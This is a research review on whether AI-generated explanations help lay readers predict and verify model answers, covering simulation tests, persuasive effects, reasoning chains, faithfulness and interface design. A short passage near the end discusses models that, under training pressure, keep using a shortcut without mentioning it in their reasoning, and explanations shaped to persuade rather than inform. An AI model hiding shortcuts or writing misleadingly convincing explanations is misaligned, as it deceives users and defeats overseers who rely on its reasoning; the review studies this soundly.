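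Mayne and colleagues tested whether these gains depend on models having special insight into their own behaviour, since any sensible argument for the answer might have helped the readers as much. They swapped each explanation for one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The advantage appeared in all five families, so it is probably real, but roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to the one it was explaining.

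Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to predict the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The smallest models had the highest rates, while the reported rates for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models were between about 6% and 9%.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect it to go straight again if the men and women changed places. When they were swapped, it chose to swerve, killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The stated principle was consistent with the first answer but did not determine it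 on its own.

Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. But in questions about income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect, which suggests that models don't mislead readers mainly about sensitive matters such as gender. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts.

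Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions also suit explanations unusually well. Each description is a fixed list of facts, the model's explanation identifies which of them mattered, and the new case changes one or two. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for open-ended prompts on which the target models had made mistakes or behaved unusually. Five language models, ranging from weak to strong, predicted the target models' behaviour no better with ordinary self-explanations than with the transcript alone. The researchers then trained the target models to explain themselves. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the target model's behaviour, and these were often wrong.

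### What happened when people read the explanations

Hong and Roth ran their two-round test of self-explanations with 28 people, who predicted how a "robot" (GPT-4) would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions. The questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some general knowledge and a little reasoning. Hong and Roth instructed people to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own.

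People's accuracy at predicting the robot rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. With 700 predictions in each round, that is about 14 more correct answers, which may well be due to chance. On Mayne and colleagues' measure, it is an NSG of 0.020/0.386, or about 5%. Yet people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone saw the explanation in the second round, so a second look at the question may have contributed to both increases.

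The results varied with the kind of follow-up question, although people made only 100 predictions per kind in each round. Explanations helped most, by 6 points, when the follow-up added background facts to the original question. They made almost no difference when a language model had written the follow-up freely. People did worst when the follow-up reversed an assumption, for instance by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king. They predicted the robot's answer correctly 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

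Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. Hong and Roth conclude from these notes that people succeed when the explanation includes a criterion they can apply to the new question. In one example, the robot had explained that certain programmes provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant inferred from this eligibility condition that few American students are guaranteed lunch.

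People had more trouble when the follow-up changed something the explanation had not covered. One participant read an explanation that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant could not tell whether the robot would still say that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. A persuasive detail could also mislead people. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case of someone abandoning a correct prediction because of a detail irrelevant to the robot's answer.

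Even a clear criterion may not let readers predict a model's answer if they lack the facts to apply it. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. A reader asked to predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill knows to compare the weights, but doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

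Hong and Roth chose their examples to illustrate patterns in the results and did not count how often each kind of reasoning occurred. Still, the idea fits several other experiments. The two-feature formula for flat prices is a criterion that anyone can apply to a new flat, and people did predict that model better. The ranges in the loan experiment were another such criterion. Anchor's rule about "bittersweet" was one too, but it stopped applying once someone removed the word.

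### Why do model readers gain more than people?

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30, compared with 2 points for people.

Much of this difference may come from the scoring. People had to make a prediction every time, while the language models could apparently decline if the robot's answer gave too little information. Declining seems to have counted as a failure, since the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations on one set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would average 50%. Under such scoring, a reader who declines 40% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right scores 36%. If this reader answers every question after seeing explanations, with the same 60% accuracy, the score rises by 24 points although the predictions are no better. The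 language models' gains may therefore come partly from declining fewer questions.

The scoring cannot explain the gains Mayne and colleagues found, because their readers predicted every answer. But those readers had an easier kind of question. If an explanation says a patient's age was decisive and the new patient differs only in age, the reader has an obvious reason to expect a different answer. The follow-up questions in Hong and Roth's study were less closely tied to the explanation. The gap is also smaller than the normalised figures suggest. People gained 2 percentage points, while Mayne and colleagues' readers gained about 4 to 11. Only 28 people took part, so the true human gain could be within that range, or zero.

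People may also have had less to learn from the explanations. Many assumed that the robot would answer a similar question the same way, and they were often right. On three of the seven kinds of follow-up, people were right at least 76% of the time without an explanation. But this can't be the main reason, because explanations helped just as little on most of the kinds where people had plenty of room to improve.

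Other differences between human and model readers are plausible but untested. People may be reluctant to change a prediction they have already made. Language models have learned from much of the same text as the model they are predicting, so they may fill the gaps in its explanation in the same way. If so, an explanation could be informative to them but useless to a lay reader. It is doubtful that language models can stand in for people in such tests, since the model reader in Hong and Roth's study agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

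### Quoted sentences and written reasoning

Researchers usually test feature attributions and self-explanations separately because the two look so different. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) put both into words and compared them in the same simulation test. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A larger one, GPT-5 mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

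For the attributions, a program measured which sentence or word in the passage had most influenced the answer. The explanation either quoted this evidence in a fixed template or was a fluent version written by another language model. The self-explanations were either step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering or a short justification of its answer. The table gives the increase in the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly, as a range across the three models.

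| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Short justification | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words did not help here, just as they had not helped people in several earlier experiments. A whole sentence helped much more, partly because of how the attribution method selected it. For one model, the most influential sentence brought a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a randomly chosen one. Rewriting the explanations as fluent prose removed most of the benefit, so a designer who does this to please lay users may remove the useful information. The gain from quoted sentences also depended heavily on which model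 made the predictions. When a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted the same model's outputs, that gain fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still brought 17.9.

A more serious limitation of the comparison, for anyone interested in human readers, is that GPT-5 mini was given the questions, the first answer and sometimes the explanation, but not the Wikipedia passage. An explanation that quoted or described the passage therefore gave GPT-5 mini facts it needed for the next question, even if it revealed nothing about the model. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini guessed 1890. With the step-by-step reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

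Two other results suggest that such facts account for much of the benefit. One model's step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about that model's own answers by 24.0 points and about the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, which had no passage to describe, step-by-step reasoning helped language models no more than short justifications did. The later study did not test people. A person who had the passage could have read about the Office of Eastern Medicine there, so step-by-step reasoning might help such a reader much less than it helped GPT-5 mini.

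## Do explanations written by language models inform or only persuade?

Explanations written by language models do some of both, and readers find it hard to tell which. A language model can write a sensible explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and got a usable paragraph each time. Participants rated the two kinds of justification almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

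Older kinds of explanation sometimes look odd when the model has gone wrong. A heatmap can only mark parts of the picture, so if the model relied on the background, the marks fall there. But a written explanation can bring in facts from outside the input, leave out whatever doesn't fit and join the rest into a smooth argument. It nearly always seems to support the answer, because that is what the user asked for.

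Text that is easy to read can still be hard to check. In one of its paragraphs, ChatGPT explained that Brazil does not have more than two thirds of South America's people, because it has about 213 million out of roughly 440 million. A reader can see that 213 million is less than two thirds of 440 million, but needs an encyclopaedia to check the numbers themselves. Readers can therefore often tell from the text alone whether the reasons support the answer, but seldom whether the reasons are true.

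### Explanations and sources for hard questions

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. An invented assistant called Theta helped them and was right half the time. Participants did not know this and got no feedback after answering a question. Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

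| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. Average accuracy rose by 3 points, but only to 47.7%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Sources raised accuracy more, by 8 points, because people accepted more right answers and 10 points fewer wrong ones. When people had both explanations and sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they had neither, so the explanations seem to have removed most of the protection that sources gave against them.

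Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, people wrote down a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 27.6% of the time if it also gave an explanation. They were also more confident in their own answers when they saw an explanation. In everyday use, a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. The comparison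 is rough because the contradictions came from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

Links can only directly help people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users of ordinary chatbots can't take for granted.

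### Do people learn to distrust a bad adviser?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people get better at judging a language model as they use it. Participants first answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability on their own, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

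Participants had five conversations with an assistant and could question it in each one. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants learned nothing useful about the assistant's reliability. The consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

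Assistants were more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than for a false one only if the participant had been very confident to begin with. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and similar students had answered only 47% of the questions correctly in a trial run. When questions are this hard, people have little knowledge of their own to test an argument against.

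Explanations can sway even people who know the subject. *Arguments that Alter Minds* collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Explanations written by language models raised the ratings when they argued for an answer and lowered them when they argued against it.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) warns that the effect could be stronger in specialised subjects, where people have less knowledge with which to counter an argument.

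*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations could strengthen people's belief in misinformation, and that neither a habit of careful thinking nor low trust in AI necessarily protected them. But people found the explanations less credible when the reasons had no bearing on the claim, which fits the result for self-contradictory explanations. People can sometimes detect bad logic from the text alone, but they can't detect a false statement in a valid argument that way.

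### Bogus explanations and wrong ones

If fluent text persuades by itself, an explanation with no connection to the model should persuade as well as a real one. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested such "bogus" explanations on 40 people and compared them with 40 others who saw only predictions. Participants read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision songs, heard 20 seconds of each, and guessed whether the song had come first or last. They could change their guesses after seeing the predictions of a pretend AI, which was right half the time.

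The bogus explanations did not make the AI more persuasive. Participants in both groups switched to its answer in about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without. People who saw explanations did report slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 participants filled in that questionnaire.

This is weak evidence that people can resist bogus explanations. Hardly anyone in either group switched answers, probably because they had already committed to one, so the explanations had little chance to mislead them. Some explanations also contained an obvious clue that they were bogus, since they praised the singer's delivery although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Nobody mentioned this, and most of those who commented found the explanations at least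 somewhat plausible.

A wrong explanation can also accompany a right answer. Accepting the answer does no harm, but the reader may learn something false from the explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4o that was always right, but one group got no explanation, one got a correct explanation and one got a wrong explanation. The wrong explanations described features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

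| Support during the task | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. After the advice stopped, the group that had seen wrong explanations scored 2 points lower than the group that had received advice alone, which is well within chance, and 12 points higher than people who had never had help. Spitzer and colleagues point to the drop in accuracy when the advice stopped, but that drop was 22.7 points with wrong explanations and 22.5 points with no explanations, so it mostly reflects the loss of advice that was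 always correct.

The descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). They had apparently learned to recognise the buildings from the labelled photographs but picked up false ideas about what defined each style. However, correct explanations did not improve the descriptions over advice alone. A language model scored the descriptions, in good but imperfect agreement with two human raters. The experiment had 40 people per group, too few to rule out a moderate effect on later accuracy.

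Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) report that misleading explanations influenced people even when the accompanying advice on logic puzzles was accurate. They call this the "XAI halo effect". The answer was right in both experiments, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many newer language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users a summary of it. The reasoning seems to show directly how the model reached its answer, which would make it more valuable than a justification written afterwards.

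*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared one-sided explanations, which argued that an answer was right, with two-sided ones, which gave arguments for and against it. The participants had finished high school, but most could not solve the problems, which came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. In each of five groups, 25 people judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Half of the answers were correct.

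| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

In the table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they told the two apart as well as people who saw two-sided explanations did. Even one-sided explanations widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. If these explanations had only made people more trusting, people would have accepted more answers of both kinds. The results therefore do not support the conclusion of Palod and colleagues that reasoning and one-sided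 explanations persuade without informing, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The groups were too small to settle the question. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so even the largest improvement in the last column, about 15 points, could be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are worth testing in a larger experiment because people who saw them accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, though that share was still nearly half.

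In 83.0% of cases, people said that a one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, so it could not have been describing how it reached the answer itself. Readers evidently mistook a clear argument for a description of how the AI had reached its answer.

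When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most answers in this second group were wrong, so confusing reasoning may have served as a warning. If so, a tidier summary for lay readers could remove that warning.

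Other experiments suggest that lay readers overlook many errors in written reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers an AI's moral judgement of a situation, along with a picture and the AI's reasoning. In some versions, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each participant saw one version and had to say whether the reasoning contained an error.

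People reported an error 69.0% of the time when the reasoning contained a contradiction and 66.3% when it contained an invented detail, but only 39.4% when it was missing a step. They also reported one 15.5% of the time when the reasoning was sound, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning that six models produced without any tampering. The question told participants to look for errors, so readers in everyday life may catch fewer.

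A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "clearly", made people less likely to report errors. The estimated effect would reduce a detection rate of 50% to about 38%. Tone did not detectably change how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect on error reporting. Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), which suggests that people trusted the AI mainly because it reached the verdict they favoured.

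Even a reader who finds no errors in a model's reasoning may misunderstand how it works. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), people had to identify which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later step, as determined by counterfactual measurements. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time. Readers see each step as leading to the next, but the model often does not use the steps that way.

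### Turning attribution scores into prose

Some developers use a language model to turn attribution scores into sentences for lay users. Herrewijnen and colleagues see this as promising because the most faithful explanations are often the hardest to understand, but they warn that the model may read too much into the scores, leave some out or invent causes.

The film-review classifier that adds up word scores shows how this can happen. The three favourable words contributed 3.1 points, the three complaints subtracted 2.9, and the starting value added 0.3, so the answer was "positive" by a narrow margin of 0.5. A language model might write:

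> The reviewer was captivated by the gorgeous photography and charming leads, which easily outweighed some minor complaints about the story.

This version reads well but, unlike the original list of numbers, misrepresents the classifier. "Captivated" describes the reviewer's state of mind, while the scores measure only how each word affected the total. "Photography" had no score. "Easily" and "minor" are wrong because the complaints almost cancelled out the praise, which a reader deciding whether to trust the answer would want to know.

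The Eurovision experiment contains a real example, although its researchers wanted bogus explanations. They picked a random line from each song's lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation. For one Austrian song, ChatGPT found "determination and perseverance" in the line and also praised the singer's emotive delivery and the upbeat tempo, although the prompt contained nothing about either. A language model can write a convincing explanation of a meaningless score, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that the attribution behind it was good.

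Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest restricting what the language model may write, making it fill in a fixed structure, and checking the result against the original scores. A program could check that every word named in the text has a score and that the text gets its direction right, but words such as "easily" would be harder to catch. These precautions address only the wording, so they can't fix unfaithful scores. Fluency may also make an accurate explanation less useful, since rewriting attributions as smooth prose removed most of their value for predicting a model's answers in the experiment described earlier.

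### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

Fok and Weld think that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision as long as the reader can verify the answer. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and work out their reasons afterwards. Those reasons do not describe how the person reached the answer, but they may still be good ones that someone else can check.

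Herrewijnen and colleagues take a stricter view, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They agree that faithfulness is not enough, because a faithful explanation may be too technical or not relevant enough to the user's task.

Which side is right depends on whether the reader acts on a claim about the world or about the model. Fok and Weld are right about cases like the explanation about Brazil, because a reader can look up its claims about populations without knowing how the model reached its answer.

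A rejected loan applicant, however, may read that income decided the matter when the model actually reacted to the applicant's address. Earning more may then not help, and the applicant has lost the chance to object to the real reason. Such an explanation would also mislead a developer looking for a fault or a regulator looking for discrimination. For these purposes Herrewijnen and colleagues are right, and Fok and Weld would probably not disagree, because they limit their argument to single decisions. Predicting a model's next answer falls in between, because another model's explanation of the same answer can be nearly as useful as the model's own.

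The strict rule also conflicts with a recommendation from its own proponents. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a language model could give a doctor evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They want people to treat such text as arguments to evaluate, not as an account of the model's reasoning. The text doesn't need to be faithful to that reasoning if the doctor can check the evidence.

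Fok and Weld's position has a weakness when applied to lay users, who often cannot check the claims in an explanation. An unfaithful explanation makes these users more likely to accept the answer, as Kim and colleagues found, without helping them judge it. A faithful explanation might reveal an absurd reason, like the mark outside the lung, but only if the reader can recognise it as absurd.

Requiring faithfulness is also difficult in practice because no one can measure it reliably in language models. The usual test removes the words listed as important in an explanation and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may give a different answer just because someone reran it or deleted a comma. It may also give the same answer without those words, because it relies on what it learned in training. Asking for an explanation can also change the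 answer. Requiring proof of faithfulness would therefore rule out nearly all self-explanations, including many that readers could check and use.

### When training shapes the explanation

Developers train language models partly on people's preferences between answers. Kim and colleagues think this helps explain why chatbots give such detailed explanations, which people tend to prefer. Palod and colleagues suspect that this training also makes explanations satisfying at the expense of accuracy. Neither experiment tested this, but if raters can't tell a true explanation from a convincing false one, training rewards both equally.

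Training on a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as copying an answer instead of working it out. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it. Someone who reads only the reasoning cannot tell which the model did. An unmentioned shortcut is an omission, the kind of fault that participants in Park and colleagues' study were worst at noticing.

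The same could happen to explanations written for users if developers trained models to make those explanations look good, because leaving out the awkward parts is often the quickest way to do that.

Some training on written reasoning may still be safe. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, describes a framework for working out when developers can train on a model's reasoning without making it much harder to understand. The researchers also think it is important to prepare for models that people can no longer monitor by reading their reasoning.

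## How can an explanation be designed so that a lay reader can check it?

The most direct way is to put evidence that settles the answer next to the answer. Designers can also show the alternatives, state the rule that decided the case, and say what the explanation leaves open. When nobody can check the answer, designers can at least show how uncertain it is. Each of these choices has a drawback, usually that it takes more of the reader's time or leads the reader to reject some right answers.

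### Put the evidence next to the answer

A reader who has a passage from a trusted source only has to compare it with the answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Each of five groups of 16 workers saw something different with the claims. The table splits the results by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict, which it did for 78% of the claims.

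| Shown with the claim | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with the passages (73%) as with the explanation (74%), but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and only 1.0 with the explanation. The passages gave much better protection against ChatGPT's mistakes. Which is better for accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, the passages win when

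79*a* + 54(1 − *a*) > 87*a* + 35(1 − *a*),

which means when *a* is below about 70%. With such small groups, this threshold is only a rough guide. There was also no prediction-only baseline, so the experiment cannot show what ChatGPT's reasons added to its verdict.

For almost a fifth of the claims, the ten passages lacked at least one sentence that a reader needed to check the claim. A designer who uses quoted evidence therefore depends on the program that finds it.

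People also have to look at the evidence. Most participants in the experiment with the assistant Theta never opened a source link. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put two documents in boxes on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Having the documents on the same screen probably helped, but the task also encouraged checking, because people had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

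Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Every group had the documents, so it is unclear how much of this difference was due to the documents. Written explanations replaced some of the reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened both documents every time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a later report on the same experiment, found no significant difference between the groups in how often they used wrong verdicts (p = 0.307), so reading less did no detectable harm.

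Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the experiment. Participants complained about this, and some treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. Outside an experiment, it is better to name the source, since readers may otherwise trust a passage just because it is full of figures.

### Show the alternatives

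An argument for a single answer gives the reader nothing to compare it with. When ChatGPT-5 described every option in a logic question, people did far better than when it gave only its prediction. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises most decision support for explaining the machine's choice but offering little help with the other options. A proposed alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option without recommending any.

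The last row of the table gives results from a test of a simple version of this idea. People who read arguments for both sides were right 56% of the time on the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, compared with 35% for people who read only that explanation. But the people who read both sides did worse on the claims the ordinary explanation got right (73% against 87%). By the same calculation as before, two-sided arguments lead to more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. They are worth considering even when the AI is right more often than that if accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

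The group with two-sided arguments may have done worse on easy claims partly because it never learned which side ChatGPT favoured, and ChatGPT's predictions were fairly accurate. A fairer test would give both groups the prediction, so that they differed only in whether they saw an opposing argument.

One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for games won. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he ranked third, and its argument against put him fifth. A reader can't tell from these arguments which rank is correct, but can see which fact to look up. Two-sided arguments should therefore work best with sources attached, although Si and colleagues did not test that combination.

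*Criticality*, an interactive system, comes close to this design. It finds evidence for each claim in a chain of reasoning, labels the evidence as supporting, neutral or contradictory, and explains how it relates to the claim. In a small test with 13 people, participants wrote better reasons for their decisions with *Criticality* than with ChatGPT 5 Pro, though well-reasoned decisions can still be wrong.

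### State the rule and its limits

If a lender explains a refusal by writing that it "considered your overall financial situation", the applicant can't check anything. If the lender writes instead that it refuses loans whose monthly repayment exceeds a third of the applicant's income, the applicant can check whether the lender has the right income, whether the repayment exceeds a third of it, and whether a smaller loan would qualify under that rule. The applicant can also argue that a third is the wrong limit.

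The evidence for stating a criterion comes mainly from tests of whether people can predict a model's output. People predicted a language model's answers more easily when its explanation contained a condition they could apply to the next question, and loan applicants did better with ranges than with single values. However, the model may not follow the stated rule, particularly if a language model wrote the rule, so the designer should change some inputs and count how often the model does what the rule implies. A clear rule can also distract people from the case itself, as happened with the overpriced flat with three bathrooms.

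Readers also need to know where an explanation stops. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that researchers have worked mostly on making explanations easier to understand and have neglected the false conclusions that people draw from them. For the bar chart that many people over-interpreted in the study of health predictions, a suitable warning would be:

> Longer bars mean a larger influence. They do not show whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk.

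This sentence addresses the particular mistake, which a general notice that AI can be wrong would not. It should probably go in the chart's heading, because many people overlooked an instruction placed inside an explanation. The sentence might reduce over-interpretation, but that is still a guess, and every added warning makes the explanation longer.

### When no check is possible, show the uncertainty

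A reader who cannot check an answer can still decide how much weight to give it. A confidence score helps with that decision only if the AI is right more often when the score is higher. Warren and colleagues found that participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower. But the AI in this experiment was right equally often at both levels, so paying attention to its certainty could not improve participants' decisions.

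The score must also mean what readers think it means. One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI labelled the claim "False", with a certainty of 31%. Since there were only two possible answers, many readers would conclude that the claim was probably true. But the percentage came from entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probability was split between the two answers. On one common entropy-based scale, a model that gives "false" a probability of 82% has a certainty of 31%.

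Earlier studies that showed people probabilities had mixed results, and putting the uncertainty into words did not help in this one. People who read which parts of the evidence had raised or lowered the AI's certainty relied on its correct verdicts about as much as the other participants did, and the same was true of its wrong verdicts. Some found the explanations contradictory. A plainer message would be "Of 100 past answers with this score, 62 were right". To write that honestly, the designer has to keep a record of past answers and check that new cases resemble them.

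### Ask people to decide first

Even a checkable explanation fails if people accept the AI's answer without checking it. Cognitive forcing techniques are meant to prevent this, for example by making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, or by making them wait before an explanation appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people, and found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the AI.

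Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a change in the effort required. A good explanation makes checking easier, whereas cognitive forcing makes it harder to avoid thinking. The two could work well together, but forcing people to think about an explanation that contains nothing to check may only make them more suspicious. That would fit the earlier finding that people under cognitive forcing also accepted fewer correct answers.

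People dislike the effort and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction would drop them. Buçinca and colleagues also found a larger benefit among people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the technique may help least those who are most inclined to accept an answer without checking it. People who have committed to an answer may also stick to it even when the AI is right, and hardly anyone switched in the Eurovision experiment.

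Researchers have mostly tested these techniques within single sessions (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*), so little is known about what happens once the novelty wears off. Someone who has to wait before every answer for a month may learn to look at another screen during the wait.

A gentler approach is for the assistant to comment on reasoning that people have already written down. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people use two assistants to choose investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old. One assistant gave them recommendations. The other had them first write down what they planned to do and why, then inserted comments into their text. The second assistant led to slightly better portfolios, but it required more effort and gave people fewer new ideas. Participants were evenly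 split over which they preferred. Because each comment appears next to the reason it concerns, the user can weigh it separately instead of working backwards from a finished recommendation.

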